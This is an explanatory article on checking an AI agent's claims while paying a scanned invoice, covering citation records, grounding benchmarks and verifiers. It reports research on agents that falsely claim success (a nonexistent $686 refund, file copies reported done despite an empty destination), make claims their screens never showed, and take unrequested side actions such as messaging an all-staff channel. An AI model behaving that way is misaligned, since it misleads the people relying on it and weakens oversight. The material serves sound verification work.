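A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. T is 1 only if every source record passes every check. C is the share of tool calls that at least one valid record cites, and the two weights set how much that share counts. If the agent makes four tool calls and cites three, C is 0.75. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct answer with one invented source scores zero.

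Traceability accuracy, which measures how well the records pass the checks, rose from 77.5% after the first stage to 93.6% after the second. Answer accuracy rose from 73.6% to 78.2%, and tool calls fell from 4,034 to 3,486. When Yu and colleagues removed T from the reward, traceability accuracy was still 91.7%. It fell further, to 87.3%, when they removed the reward for citing more of the tool calls. So discouraging unnecessary searches seems to have helped at least as much as punishing bad records.

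The test set limits how far these figures apply to an accounts department. Its 2,550 questions come from ToolVQA, a collection of questions about pictures that the model needs tools to answer. In one, the model has to identify a motorcycle manufacturer in a picture and find out when it entered racing. None of the agent's seven tools operates a bank's website or a supplier's portal. All the training used one small model. A judge model helped both select the data and measure traceability, so some of the improvement may come from learning what such a judge accepts.

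A citation to a tool call, such as "OCR_1", doesn't show where on the page the text appeared. If the OCR program misreads a digit, a record with that citation can match the transcript and still be wrong about the invoice. The program therefore has to keep the position of each recognised line, so that a reader can trace the record back to the image.

### What commercial citation features return

Developers can also use citation features built into AI companies' services, but these have offered little for scans. Anthropic's Citations feature, introduced in January 2025, extracted the text of a PDF, divided it into sentences and returned the cited passage with its page numbers. According to Anthropic's documentation that year, the feature did not support citing images, and Claude could not cite scans without extractable text. Citations from OpenAI's file search tool, according to its 2025 documentation,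 gave the file's name and identifier but not a region within the file. Providers change these features often, so a company should test the current version with one of its own scans.

Neither feature, as documented then, would have led a checker to the total on the scanned invoice. A developer could get around this by combining Citations with OCR. Anthropic's service also accepted documents already divided into blocks, and its citations gave the block number. The developer's program could run OCR on the scan, send each recognised line as a separate block, and record each line's position. If Claude cited block 23, the program could look up the position of line 23. This is the numbered-element method, and its accuracy depends on the OCR program finding the line.

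### Source records for the invoice

The records for the agent's four claims could look like this. Coordinates for the invoice refer to the 1240 × 1754 page image, and those for the two websites refer to the original screenshots.

| Claim | Source | Region | Text in the region | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The amount is €4,180.00 | Invoice scan, page 1, captured 09:12:40 UTC | (800, 1200) to (1100, 1240) | "Total €4,180.00" | Quotation |
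| The invoice total equals the order total | Invoice scan, page 1, captured 09:12:40 UTC | (800, 1200) to (1100, 1240) | "Total €4,180.00" | Inference from both regions: same amount and currency |
| | Order 7731, captured 09:14:07 UTC | (1500, 1016) to (1900, 1064) | "Order total €4,180.00" | |
| The bank details are unchanged | None | None | None | Unsupported as worded |
| The payment was sent | Bank's confirmation page, captured 09:21:33 UTC | (620, 410) to (1480, 560) | "Payment sent", with the amount, payee and reference number | Quotation |

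Each record should also include the image's hash, the size of the image that the coordinates refer to, and the channel that produced the text. For the order page, the program has already converted the model's coordinates from the half-size screenshot to the original.

The agent originally reported that the invoice "matches the order", but two regions can support only the narrower claim in the table, that the totals are equal. If the department also wants to know whether the items and quantities agree, the record needs a pair of regions for each line of the invoice.

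No region can support the claim about the bank details as worded. The agent should leave the region empty rather than cite the account number on the invoice, which would make the claim look supported. It can instead claim only that the account number matches the one the supplier confirmed by phone, and cite both the account number on the scan and the entry in the supplier record that contains the number and the details of the call.

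Before accepting any of these records, the program should cut the region out of the stored image and run OCR on the crop. If the result differs from the text in the record, the program should reject the citation and ask the agent for a new one. This catches invented quotations and misplaced boxes without human review. The program should also save the crop and show it beside the claim in the agent's report, so a reviewer can compare the two without opening the PDF.

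## Checking that the evidence supports the claim

Running OCR on a cited region confirms that the quoted text is there, but not that it supports the claim. An agent could cite "Total €4,180.00" for the claim that the company owes €4,180.00. The quotation would be accurate, but the claim would be false if a credit note on page 2 reduced the amount owed. To catch this, a person or a judge model has to compare the meaning of the claim with the meaning of the evidence.

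The check has four steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Gather the evidence the agent observed during the whole run, not just the regions it cited.
3. Match each claim to the evidence that might support or contradict it.
4. Judge each claim as supported, contradicted or not shown.

### Splitting and judging claims

*Best-of-Evidence* (2026) points out that a checker can often verify a single value or region even when there is no reliable way to check the whole answer. To be checked separately, each claim has to make sense without the rest of the answer. For example, "it is due in 30 days" should become "the invoice for order 7731 is payable within 30 days". *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an answer with citations attached to the single word "novel", so a reader can't tell what they are supposed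 to prove.

Splitting a claim too finely loses information. If "four visits at €950.00 each" becomes two claims, a checker could find "four" in one row and "€950.00" in another, and approve both.

The next step depends on whether the claim is "contradicted" or "not shown". If the order has a different total, someone has to ask the supplier about it, but if the agent never opened the order, the agent only has to open it.

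"Not shown" can also mean either that the agent never opened the supplier record or that it opened the record and found an account number with no note of who confirmed it. Fact-checking datasets often combine both kinds of case under the label "not enough information", according to *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026). The report should make clear which happened.

### Earlier checks on text

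Researchers first developed this kind of check for written sources. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) lists three influential examples from 2023. Attributable to Identified Sources defined when a source supports a statement. Roughly, a reader of the source should agree with "According to this source, …" followed by the statement.

ALCE automated the comparison with a model that tests whether one text follows from another, and it reports two scores. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. Suppose the claim "the invoice total equals the order total" cites the total on the invoice, the total on the order page and the supplier's logo. Recall is 1 because the citations together support the claim, and precision is 2/3 because the logo adds nothing to that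 support.

FActScore splits a long answer into short factual statements and reports the share that a reference source supports. An answer with nine supported statements and one unsupported statement therefore scores 90% instead of passing or failing as a whole.

These methods compare text with text, but an agent's evidence is on screens, and the agent may answer without ever opening the page that contains it.

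### Tasks that only look finished

*EVIDENT*, the source of the earlier Coursera example, tests for this problem. Nam and colleagues wrote 220 tasks for real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people listed what an agent must see before it can justify an answer. In one task, a user with a tiny apartment and a cousin who sometimes sleeps over wants suitable furniture from IKEA. The agent has to find a compact item for guests to sleep on, confirm on the product page that it works as a bed without taking over the room, and consider visible details such as price and dimensions.

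The lists don't require a particular product or route through the site. Two annotators independently wrote lists for 50 of the tasks, and their lists required equivalent evidence in 48 of them.

A judge model answers three yes-or-no questions about each run, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- s: does the answer complete the task?
- e: did all the required evidence appear on the agent's screens?
- g: does the observed evidence support every core claim in the answer?

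Averaging over all tasks gives three rates:

task success rate = average of s

evidence success rate = average of s × e

grounded success rate = average of s × e × g

Each rate adds a condition, so it can't be higher than the one before. These are the results for the three commercial agents, which Nam and colleagues ran in May 2026:

| Agent | Language | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
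|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | English | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| | Korean | 81.3% | 70.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | English | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| | Korean | 56.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | English | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| | Korean | 74.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |

Gemini's agent seemed to finish 61 of the 70 English tasks, but only 39 of those answers (55.7% of all 70 tasks) met all three conditions. With so few tasks, the 95% range for that rate is about 44% to 67%, so the English results don't show whether Gemini's agent or GPT's was better grounded. The drop from task success to grounded success is much clearer, since it appears for all three agents in both languages.

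Across all 220 tasks, 34.5% of the Gemini agent's runs were hidden failures, in which the answer looked successful but lacked the necessary support. These made up about two in five of the tasks it seemed to finish. In 12.7% of all runs, the agent never saw some of the required evidence. In another 21.8%, it saw the evidence but made claims that went beyond it.

One agent had to find out what the health website WebMD says about burnout. It replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition linked to stress and emotional exhaustion, and offers resources for managing it. But the agent had only reached a page of search results with loosely related titles, such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and the statement it attributed to WebMD never appeared on its screen.

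In a case of the other kind, an agent looked at photos of a recreation area, as the task required, and then claimed they showed a child playing in the sand. The human annotators did not accept that the photos supported this claim.

Nam and colleagues also told Gemini's agent not to rely on its own knowledge. Its grounded success rate in English fell from 55.7% to 48.6%, and to 45.7% when they added examples of good practice. They conclude that instructions alone are not enough. But the agent also finished fewer tasks, so its hidden failures fell from 22 of the 70 tasks to 16, and to 11 with the examples. An accounts department might accept that trade, because an unfinished task is usually easier to notice than an unsupported report.

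### Why the judge works better from text

*EVIDENT*'s judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, first turns each screenshot into a written record of the visible text and of details such as icons, badges and photos. It then splits the agent's answer into claims and matches both the claims and the required checks to entries in this record. Finally, it decides whether those entries support the claims and satisfy the checks. It can't use the agent's reasoning or its own general knowledge as evidence.

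To test the first stage, Nam and colleagues gave the same judge the same runs, either as a written record or as raw screenshots. With the written record, the judge agreed with people on 89% to 97% of cases, depending on the length of the run, but with screenshots it agreed on only 58% to 72%. Shrinking the screenshots so that the judge can view them all together makes small details illegible, while showing them in batches makes it hard to connect evidence from different parts of the run. The written record preserves details from each screen and lets the judge consider the whole run at once.

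However, the later stages can't use anything the first stage leaves out. In one furniture task, a product photo supported the agent's description of a round tabletop and slim legs. The written record omitted those details, and all three judge models tested failed to recognise the answer as grounded. The main judge agreed with people 95% of the time on tasks that depended on matching words to the site's labels, but 86% of the time on those that depended on visual cues.

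If someone has crossed out a line on an invoice by hand, OCR could transcribe the digits and lose the stroke through them. The judge should therefore receive the image of the cited region as well as the text.

Two of *EVIDENT*'s design choices would need changing for invoices. The first-stage instructions let the model restore common Korean product terms that look slightly corrupted, as long as it notes the uncertainty, but a record of an invoice should contain the characters as printed. The final stage receives only the entries that the matching stage selected as support, so if the matching stage misses a credit note that contradicts the claim, the final stage can't find it. The matching stage should therefore search separately for evidence against each claim.

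For simple quotations, an ordinary program can compare the claim with the cited text. A judge model is more useful when the claim summarizes the text or words it differently.

A verdict of "not shown" also doesn't reveal where the agent went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could find the step that caused a wrong answer in an agent's run. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it 41.1% of the time. For tool-use errors, the five commercial models averaged 11.6%. These were 2025 models, and the test excluded easy cases, so current models may do better on ordinary runs. Still, a company that wants to fix the cause should have a person look at the run instead of relying on a model's explanation.

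### Whether strict checking punishes common sense

An agent that combines what it sees with what it already knows, as people routinely do, may give a sensible, correct answer and still fail *EVIDENT*'s test. *EVIDENT* instructs its judge to reject any recommendation or comparison that the judge can defend only with words such as "likely" or "suggests".

Nam and colleagues reply that they measure whether the agent verified its answer separately from whether the answer is correct. An unverified correct answer still counts towards the task success rate. Their tasks also involve things like prices and availability, which a model can't know from training because they change. But Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the strict rule may give too little credit to answers that combine observed evidence with reasonable common sense, and that the scores don't fully measure how useful an agent is.

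Judges can also wrongly reject a correct answer because of how the agent found it. When one agent had to check for storm warnings in Oklahoma City, it used the weather service's search box and correctly reported that there were none. The human annotator and one judge accepted this answer, but two other judges, including the main one, rejected it because the agent hadn't opened the city's alerts page.

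*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on 80 agent runs that people had also graded. Giving the judges written criteria for each task made their approvals more reliable. But it also led the stronger judges, especially GPT-4o, to reject more runs that people considered successful, because some of the criteria were too strict. Bai and colleagues accept these extra rejections because they use the judge to train agents, and rewarding a false success could teach an agent bad habits.

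For the invoice, a company can be strict about the facts and still let the agent use common sense, as long as it states its assumptions. Suppose the invoice lists "maintenance visits" and the order lists "service calls". These are probably the same thing, but neither document shows this. The agent can quote both terms and add "assuming these refer to the same work". A reviewer can then accept or reject the assumption without having to find it first. The agent doesn't need to make assumptions about amounts and account numbers, because it can read them directly.

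### Support and use are different questions

A region can support a claim even if the model never used it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that already knows the capital of Germany, which can write "Berlin" and then look for a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. They call this post-rationalisation and found it in up to 57% of the citations in their 2024 experiment. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped to cause it.

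Wang and colleagues explain why asking whether a source supports a claim and asking whether it influenced the model require different tests. A checker can judge support by reading the claim and the source. Testing influence usually requires removing or changing the source and running the model again. The model's attention is not enough to establish influence, since *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that vision-language models often attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly.

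For a particular payment, whether the invoice supports the agent's claim matters more than whether the agent used the invoice to make it. If the agent reports a total of €4,180.00 and the invoice shows that total, a reviewer can confirm the claim however the agent arrived at it. Whether the agent used the invoice matters for predicting how it will handle future ones, because an agent that relies on the usual amount may be wrong when the total changes.

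### The masking test

The usual test of whether a model used a region is to hide it:

1. Ask the model the question with the full image.
2. Cover the cited region and ask again.
3. Cover an irrelevant region of the same size and ask again.
4. Compare the answers.

If the answer changes only when the cited region is covered, the model probably depended on that region. Covering other regions for comparison is necessary because any grey box might confuse the model. *Evidence-RL* (2026) uses this comparison in training to reward answers that depend more on the relevant region than on others. *DeFacto* (2025) trains models to answer "unknown" when the evidence is hidden. It also covers irrelevant regions in some examples so that the models don't learn to answer "unknown" whenever they see a covered patch.

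Researchers also use masking to build datasets, because it can locate evidence without people drawing boxes. For DocAttriBench, De Grandis and colleagues covered each element of a page in turn and measured the change in perplexity, which is lower when a model finds the correct answer more likely. The score for a region is

score = log(perplexity with the region covered) − log(perplexity with the full page)

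Suppose the model gives each piece of the answer a probability of 0.9 with the full page and 0.1 with the total covered. The perplexities are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, so the score is the log of their ratio, log 9, or about 2.2. An irrelevant region would score close to zero. De Grandis and colleagues kept the highest-scoring element as the evidence and discarded questions where its score was too low or too close to the runner-up's. This gave them 295,554 questions with marked evidence. For some of the source datasets, human checkers found that more than 95% of the marked regions were correct. CiteVQA also used masking to decide which evidence was essential.

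### When the same fact appears twice

Masking can mislead when a document repeats a fact. An invoice may show its total in the table and again on a payment slip at the bottom. If a program covers only the table, the model can read the slip and give the same answer.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for such copies in a widely used set of questions about long PDFs. In their main sample, 19.5% of questions had a copy of a required fact outside the marked evidence. When they added a smaller sample, 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports had one. An AI model did the labelling, and human reviewers found it had missed some copies, so the overall share may be closer to a third.

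They then gave four models sets of six pages that always included a copy. After they covered the marked evidence, 76% to 94% of the previously correct answers were still correct, but only 20% to 53% were when they covered the copies too. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, the model depended on the fact, but hiding one region did not reveal that dependence. Each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers to test, so these percentages are rough, but the effect was large for all four.

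This also affects datasets built by masking. Of the questions Yuan and colleagues had examined, DocAttriBench kept 68% of those without a copy but only 37% of those with one. Its filter for ambiguous cases probably explains much of the difference. DocAttriBench scores are therefore a weaker measure of how a model handles documents with repeated content, such as many invoices and financial reports.

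A company shouldn't reject a claim just because the answer stays the same when the cited region is covered. EVICT, a method from 2026, withholds answers on that basis. According to Yuan and colleagues, this rule would withhold 86% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers when the fact also appeared elsewhere, even if the model cited the right region, compared with 16% when the fact appeared only once.

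Covering every copy works better. Yuan and colleagues built a program that finds copies automatically. It achieved 78% of the improvement that came from covering all the copies they had labelled, but it missed many copies. On an invoice, the model could also work out a hidden total from the other amounts. If the total appears in two places, covering one or both can't show which one the model read.

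A developer can also change the evidence instead of hiding it. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) describes a test that edits the visual details a model cites for its answer, then checks whether the model responds consistently. For the invoice, a developer could make a test copy with a different total, changing it everywhere it appears and adjusting the items and tax to match. If the agent still reports €4,180.00, it isn't reading the invoice.

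These tests require extra runs and altered documents, so they are best done on samples before a company starts using an agent, and again when it changes the model. The check for support should cover every claim that a payment depends on.

### Applying the procedure to "it matches the order"

The agent's claim that the invoice "matches the order" is a comparison, and neither document contains the word "matches". Under *EVIDENT*'s strict rule for comparisons, a judge would probably reject it even if every detail agreed. The solution is to split the claim into facts the agent can read and a rule for comparing them. The accounts department has to choose the rule. For example, it could require that the order number, items, quantities, prices and total are all equal, and that no later amendment changes them.

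Suppose the invoice bills four maintenance visits at €950.00 each, while the order lists five at €760.00. Both come to €3,800.00 before tax, so the totals agree:

| Claim | Invoice | Order page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order numbers are the same | "Order 7731" | "Order 7731" | Supported |
| The totals are equal | "Total €4,180.00" | "Order total €4,180.00" | Supported |
| The number of visits is the same | 4 | 5 | Contradicted |
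| The price per visit is the same | €950.00 | €760.00 | Contradicted |
| No amendment or credit note changes the amount | Page 2 not opened | Lower part not seen | Not shown |

A program can make the first four comparisons once it has the values. For the last one, the agent has to open page 2 and scroll to the bottom of the order page. A reviewer can also check the stored full-page capture of the order, but the agent can't cite that capture as something it observed.

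Until the agent has checked the unread parts of both documents, it should report: "The invoice and order 7731 have the same total, but the invoice bills four visits at €950.00 and the order lists five at €760.00. I have not checked page 2 of the invoice or the lower part of the order page."

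## Checking an agent's report that the task is done

Unlike the claims about the invoice and the order, the claim "the payment was sent" describes a change the agent was supposed to make. The invoice total was on the page before the agent opened it, and a checker can read it again in the stored image. A payment has to be made in the bank's system, but a screenshot shows only what the bank's website displayed at one moment.

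The display may not match the result. The agent may fill in the payment form but never submit it, or submit it and miss a request for a second person's approval. The website may also display "Payment sent" when the bank has only accepted the instruction, and the bank may later reject the payment because the account is short of money. The confirmation page therefore proves that the website displayed those words at 09:21, but not that the money left the account.

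Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested seven models on a similar problem by asking them to copy a file to another site in a storage network and confirm that it had arrived. Like many banks, the network accepts a request immediately and carries it out afterwards. In 23 of 56 runs, the file hadn't arrived within the 30-second limit, but the agents reported 21 of those runs as complete. The agent had checked something first in all but one of the 21. Six times it saw that the destination was empty and reported success anyway. Five times it took the successful submission of the request as proof of arrival.

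### How often agents wrongly report success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents' false claims of success in simulated customer service. In one run, an agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database contained no refund. Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, but in only 3% of the failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that independent checking may explain the difference, but cautions that one such setting can't prove it.

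Asking another model to read the conversation did not help much. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none of the five judge models scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. They gave higher ratings to runs that ended with confident language, whether or not the agent had succeeded. The judges included GPT-4o and other models that are now old, but a newer model would also have trouble if the conversation lacked the necessary evidence.

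*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related error in programming, in which an agent treats an intermediate step or a limited test as proof of the final result. An agent handling the invoice would make the equivalent error if it reported a payment because its click on "Send" worked.

### Attested and asserted evidence

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier, a system that checks whether an agent completed its task. The verifier separates attested evidence, which is an observation of the state of things, such as a database entry, from asserted evidence, which is only the agent's own statement or intention, such as its closing message. The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but not to establish that the agent met a requirement.

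A screenshot's class depends on when the surrounding program took it. A filled-in payment form captured before the click on "Send" shows what the agent intended to pay, so it is only asserted evidence of a payment. A page captured after the click is attested evidence. The program assigns these labels according to how it obtained the evidence, so the model can't upgrade its own claim.

The agent can also create evidence that looks independent. If it marks the invoice "paid" in the accounting software, that entry is another statement by the agent, even though it is in a company database. *StateAct* (2026) handles this with a separate checker that never sees the agent's account of its work. The checker has to find the file or database that the task was supposed to change, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. For the invoice, the checker would need to look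 at the bank's record of the payment.

### Writing the criteria before seeing the run

A judge that sees the agent's work first may adjust its standards to fit. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, encountered this while developing Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which they published in April. When one model call both wrote and applied the criteria, the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. They therefore separated the steps:

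1. A model writes the success criteria from the task alone, without seeing the run.
2. It scores every screenshot for relevance to every criterion, and keeps the most relevant ones for each criterion.
3. It scores the run using only the text record of the agent's actions, then again using the screenshots. Differences between the scores can expose invented success.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
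5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

For the payment, a criterion might be "the bank shows a payment of €4,180.00 to the confirmed account". Scoring every screenshot matters because the decisive one may come from the middle of a long run. If the agent reports a payment but the screenshots end at an unsent form, the second score should be lower than the first.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, using 140 runs graded by their own experts and 106 graded by outside annotators. A false acceptance is a failed run that the judge marks as successful, and a missed success is a successful run that it marks as failed.

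| Judge and model | False acceptances, own experts / outside annotators | Missed successes, own experts / outside annotators |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

With their original models, the earlier judges wrongly accepted at least 45% and 22% of failed runs. Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the verifier's design, but the rows with GPT-5.2 show that a newer model accounts for much of it on the first set. The design makes a clearer difference on the second set. The verifier's 8% on the second set is a better guide than its 1% on the first, because they used the first set while developing it. The verifier still missed nearly a third of the real successes.

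Rosset and colleagues measured the verifier's agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 on the first set and 0.58 on the second, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 among the outside annotators. They conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

However, the 0.58 uses grades that the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. Against the grades they gave beforehand, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39. Seeing the verdict may have influenced the annotators, but it also helped them find real errors. One annotator had accepted a list of services at a parcel shop because the services sounded normal, then rechecked the screenshots and found that none showed them.

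The Universal Verifier works from recordings. It can establish that a confirmation page appeared, but it can't ask the bank what happened next.

### Checking files and databases as well as screens

VeriCUA, which researchers from Google and the University of Hong Kong published in October, can also inspect the live system after the agent stops. It looks at the available applications and data before writing its requirements, so that it knows where to find evidence. It must derive every mandatory requirement from the user's instruction, not from what it finds. It then chooses checks, such as taking a new screenshot, reading a file or querying a database. Its access is read-only, so checking a payment would not risk sending another one.

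With live access, the verifier gives each requirement one of three verdicts:

- **Met:** at least one attested reading of stored data confirms it.
- **Unmet:** at least two separate checks contradict it.
- **Unknown:** the evidence does not settle it.

The task succeeds if the agent met every mandatory requirement and fails if it missed any. Otherwise, the verifier abstains from giving a verdict.

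Sun and colleagues tested it on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). They compared it with a single-pass judge, a model that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot:

| Test | False acceptances, single-pass judge | False acceptances, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Correct when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
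| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

The single-pass judge is a weak comparison because it couldn't see earlier screens. On OSWorld, a model-written script that inspected the system did only slightly better, with a false acceptance rate of 25.9%. VeriCUA's rate of 13.9% is probably too high, because Sun and colleagues found that about 18 of its 28 false acceptances were successful runs that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures. These labeling mistakes may also have inflated the other judges' error rates.

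In a separate comparison on AndroidWorld, VeriCUA decided 45% of the runs using only the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases, with no increase in false acceptances.

A verifier should count results as well as look for them. In one phone task, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media database, while two other judges accepted the run. Likewise, an agent that sends the same payment three times leaves a confirmation page that looks correct.

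### What abstention costs

A verifier can avoid every false acceptance by never giving a verdict, so its accuracy means little without the share of cases it decided. If it left payments undecided at the same rate as OSWorld tasks, an accounts department checking 1,000 payments would have to review about 220 itself. Payments may be easier to check than OSWorld's varied desktop tasks, because banks keep orderly transaction lists, but the department should measure the rate on its own payments.

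Treating an abstention as a failure avoids the review but miscounts some successes as failures. The OSWorld figures imply that VeriCUA left about 80 of 361 runs undecided, and that the agent had succeeded in slightly more than half of those. Developers who use a verifier to select training examples lose useful data when they discard these successes. In an accounts department, a program that treats "unknown" as "failed" may make the agent repeat a payment that had already gone through.

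If the result is "unknown", the agent should therefore neither report success nor retry. Someone can then search the bank's records for the invoice number. In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a phone agent that reports a task as "unverified" when it can't confirm the result. Their checks reduced false claims of completion by about a third, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

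### Long runs and unwanted side effects

Paying an invoice may take 20 steps, but checking a month of invoices could take hundreds. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, October 2026) tests how well judges grade long computer tasks. It contains 1,373 instructions, each paired with a recording, with a median of 121 steps. People performed each task correctly, then did a closely related one. The researchers created failures by swapping the two instructions, so that each recording showed competent work on a slightly different request.

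The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9% on the harder part of the test and 92.6% on the easier part. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing gives 50%. On the harder part, the judge rejected 90.0% of the failures but accepted only 71.8% of the successes. Tools didn't help every model, and Qwen 3.6 27B did better when it received the whole recording at once.

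Judges had particular trouble with side effects, where the agent achieves the goal but also does something harmful or unwanted. No judge correctly rejected and labelled more than 24.1% of these cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run even though the recording showed a message going to a company's all-staff channel, which the instruction had not requested. For an invoice, a similar side effect would be saving the supplier's new account number as the default for future payments.

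The final screen was not enough to judge these tasks: in a separate test, a judge that saw only the instruction and the last screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than chance. Real agents also crash, stop early or repeat themselves, and those failures may be easier to spot than a swapped instruction. But paying the right amount to the wrong supplier is a near miss, like a swapped instruction.

### What needs access to the live system

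A recording is better for some questions, and the live system is better for others:

| Question | Recording of the run | Live access to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| What amount and account number did the agent enter? | Yes | Only if the bank stored them |
| Did a confirmation page appear? | Yes | Usually not, because the page is gone |
| Did the bank carry out the payment? | No, unless the agent later opened its status | Yes, once the bank updates its records |
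| Is there exactly one payment for this invoice? | Only for payments made during this run | Yes, if the search covers every account the company could have used |

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that checks recordings before the live system because recordings take less work to check. The verifier starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the actions, then looks at earlier screenshots if needed, and inspects the live system only if that evidence is not enough. To check an online book purchase, for example, it can open the shop's order page. On one set of desktop runs that people graded, it was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the best judge that used only recordings.

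To confirm a payment, the verifier should check the bank's records even if the final screenshot is convincing, because the records are the better source. It should open them afresh with its own read-only login, since the agent's browser may still display an old page.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, also use both sources, and recheck each piece of evidence before relying on it. When their verifier proposes that an account lookup returned $200, a separate step retrieves the original result and rejects the claim if the amount was $250. The system lists the evidence for each verdict. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, it caught 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs.

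Even a live reading can be wrong if it is taken too early. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside program reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent ran a test that happened to succeed before the fault returned, then reported the fault as resolved. Orzechowski and colleagues also found that a single reading at the time of the report wrongly showed 9 of 16 failed file deletions as successful.

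The researchers set the required result and deadline before the agent starts, and have a separate program keep checking until the deadline. The agent may report success only after that program confirms the result. In their file-copying test, the program confirmed 109 completions, including some that succeeded only after a retry or more waiting, and later readings contradicted none of them. It marked the other three runs as unverified. The guarantee covers only what the program checks, which in this test was the file's size and not its contents.

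A bank payment needs a longer deadline than 30 seconds. An instant euro transfer normally takes seconds, but an ordinary one may take until the next business day. The program should keep the status as "pending" until then and check again.

If the company has neither a recording nor access to the bank, it has only the agent's report. It should mark the payment "unverified", leave the invoice open and block any further attempt to pay it. A person with access to the account can look for the payment, or the department can wait for the bank statement. The department can also ask the supplier, using confirmed contact details, but a supplier that hasn't received the money yet can't tell whether the company sent it.

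### Checks for the payment, from weakest to strongest

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message that it sent the payment | The agent reported success | Whether it did anything |
| The completed form, captured before the click | The amount and account the agent intended to use | Whether it submitted the form |
| The confirmation page, captured after the click, with a reference number | The bank's website accepted an instruction | Further approval, later rejection and duplicate payments |
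| The bank's payment list, opened separately with a read-only login | The current status, and whether the list contains a duplicate | Whether a pending payment will go through |
| A booked debit in the bank's records that matches the amount, account number and invoice reference | The money left the company's account | Whether the supplier received and kept it |

The accounts department can let the agent report "the bank accepted the payment instruction" based on the confirmation page. Before the agent reports "the payment was sent", the department should require the booked debit, and the program should confirm that the invoice has only one. A bank may still return the money later, for example because the supplier has closed the account, so the program should match any returned payment to its invoice and reopen that invoice.

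## Deciding when a claim may lead to an action

The agent has to prove some of its claims before it clicks "Send", because the bank's records can show that a payment went to the wrong account but can't bring the money back. If the agent misreads the account number, a stranger may get the money, so that claim needs stronger proof than the technician's name on the invoice, where a mistake would matter little.

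Zhang and colleagues call a claim action-critical if switching it between true and false, with the user's instruction and the company's policy unchanged, would change whether the correct decision is to allow an action, ask a person, or block it. The same claim can be action-critical for one task and irrelevant to another. For example, an invoice's due date matters to an agent that schedules payments, but may not matter to one that only checks whether the amount is right.

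### Listing the conditions for a payment

A company can start its list with the fields that a payment requires. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a bank's payment agent that can read invoices and extracts five fields: the recipient's name, the bank, the account number, the amount and the reference. But a payment can be wrong even if every field is right, because the company may have already paid the invoice, or nobody with authority may have approved it. So the list also needs conditions that don't appear on the form.

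| Condition | What has to be true | Where to look besides the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The recipient is the supplier that did the work | The supplier record and the order |
| Account | The supplier wants the money in this account | Details that the supplier confirmed earlier |
| Amount | The company owes exactly this much | The order, a record of the work done, and any credit notes |
| Approval | Someone with authority approved this payment | The approval record and the current rules |
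| No duplicate | Nobody has already paid this invoice | The bank's payment list and the company's accounts |

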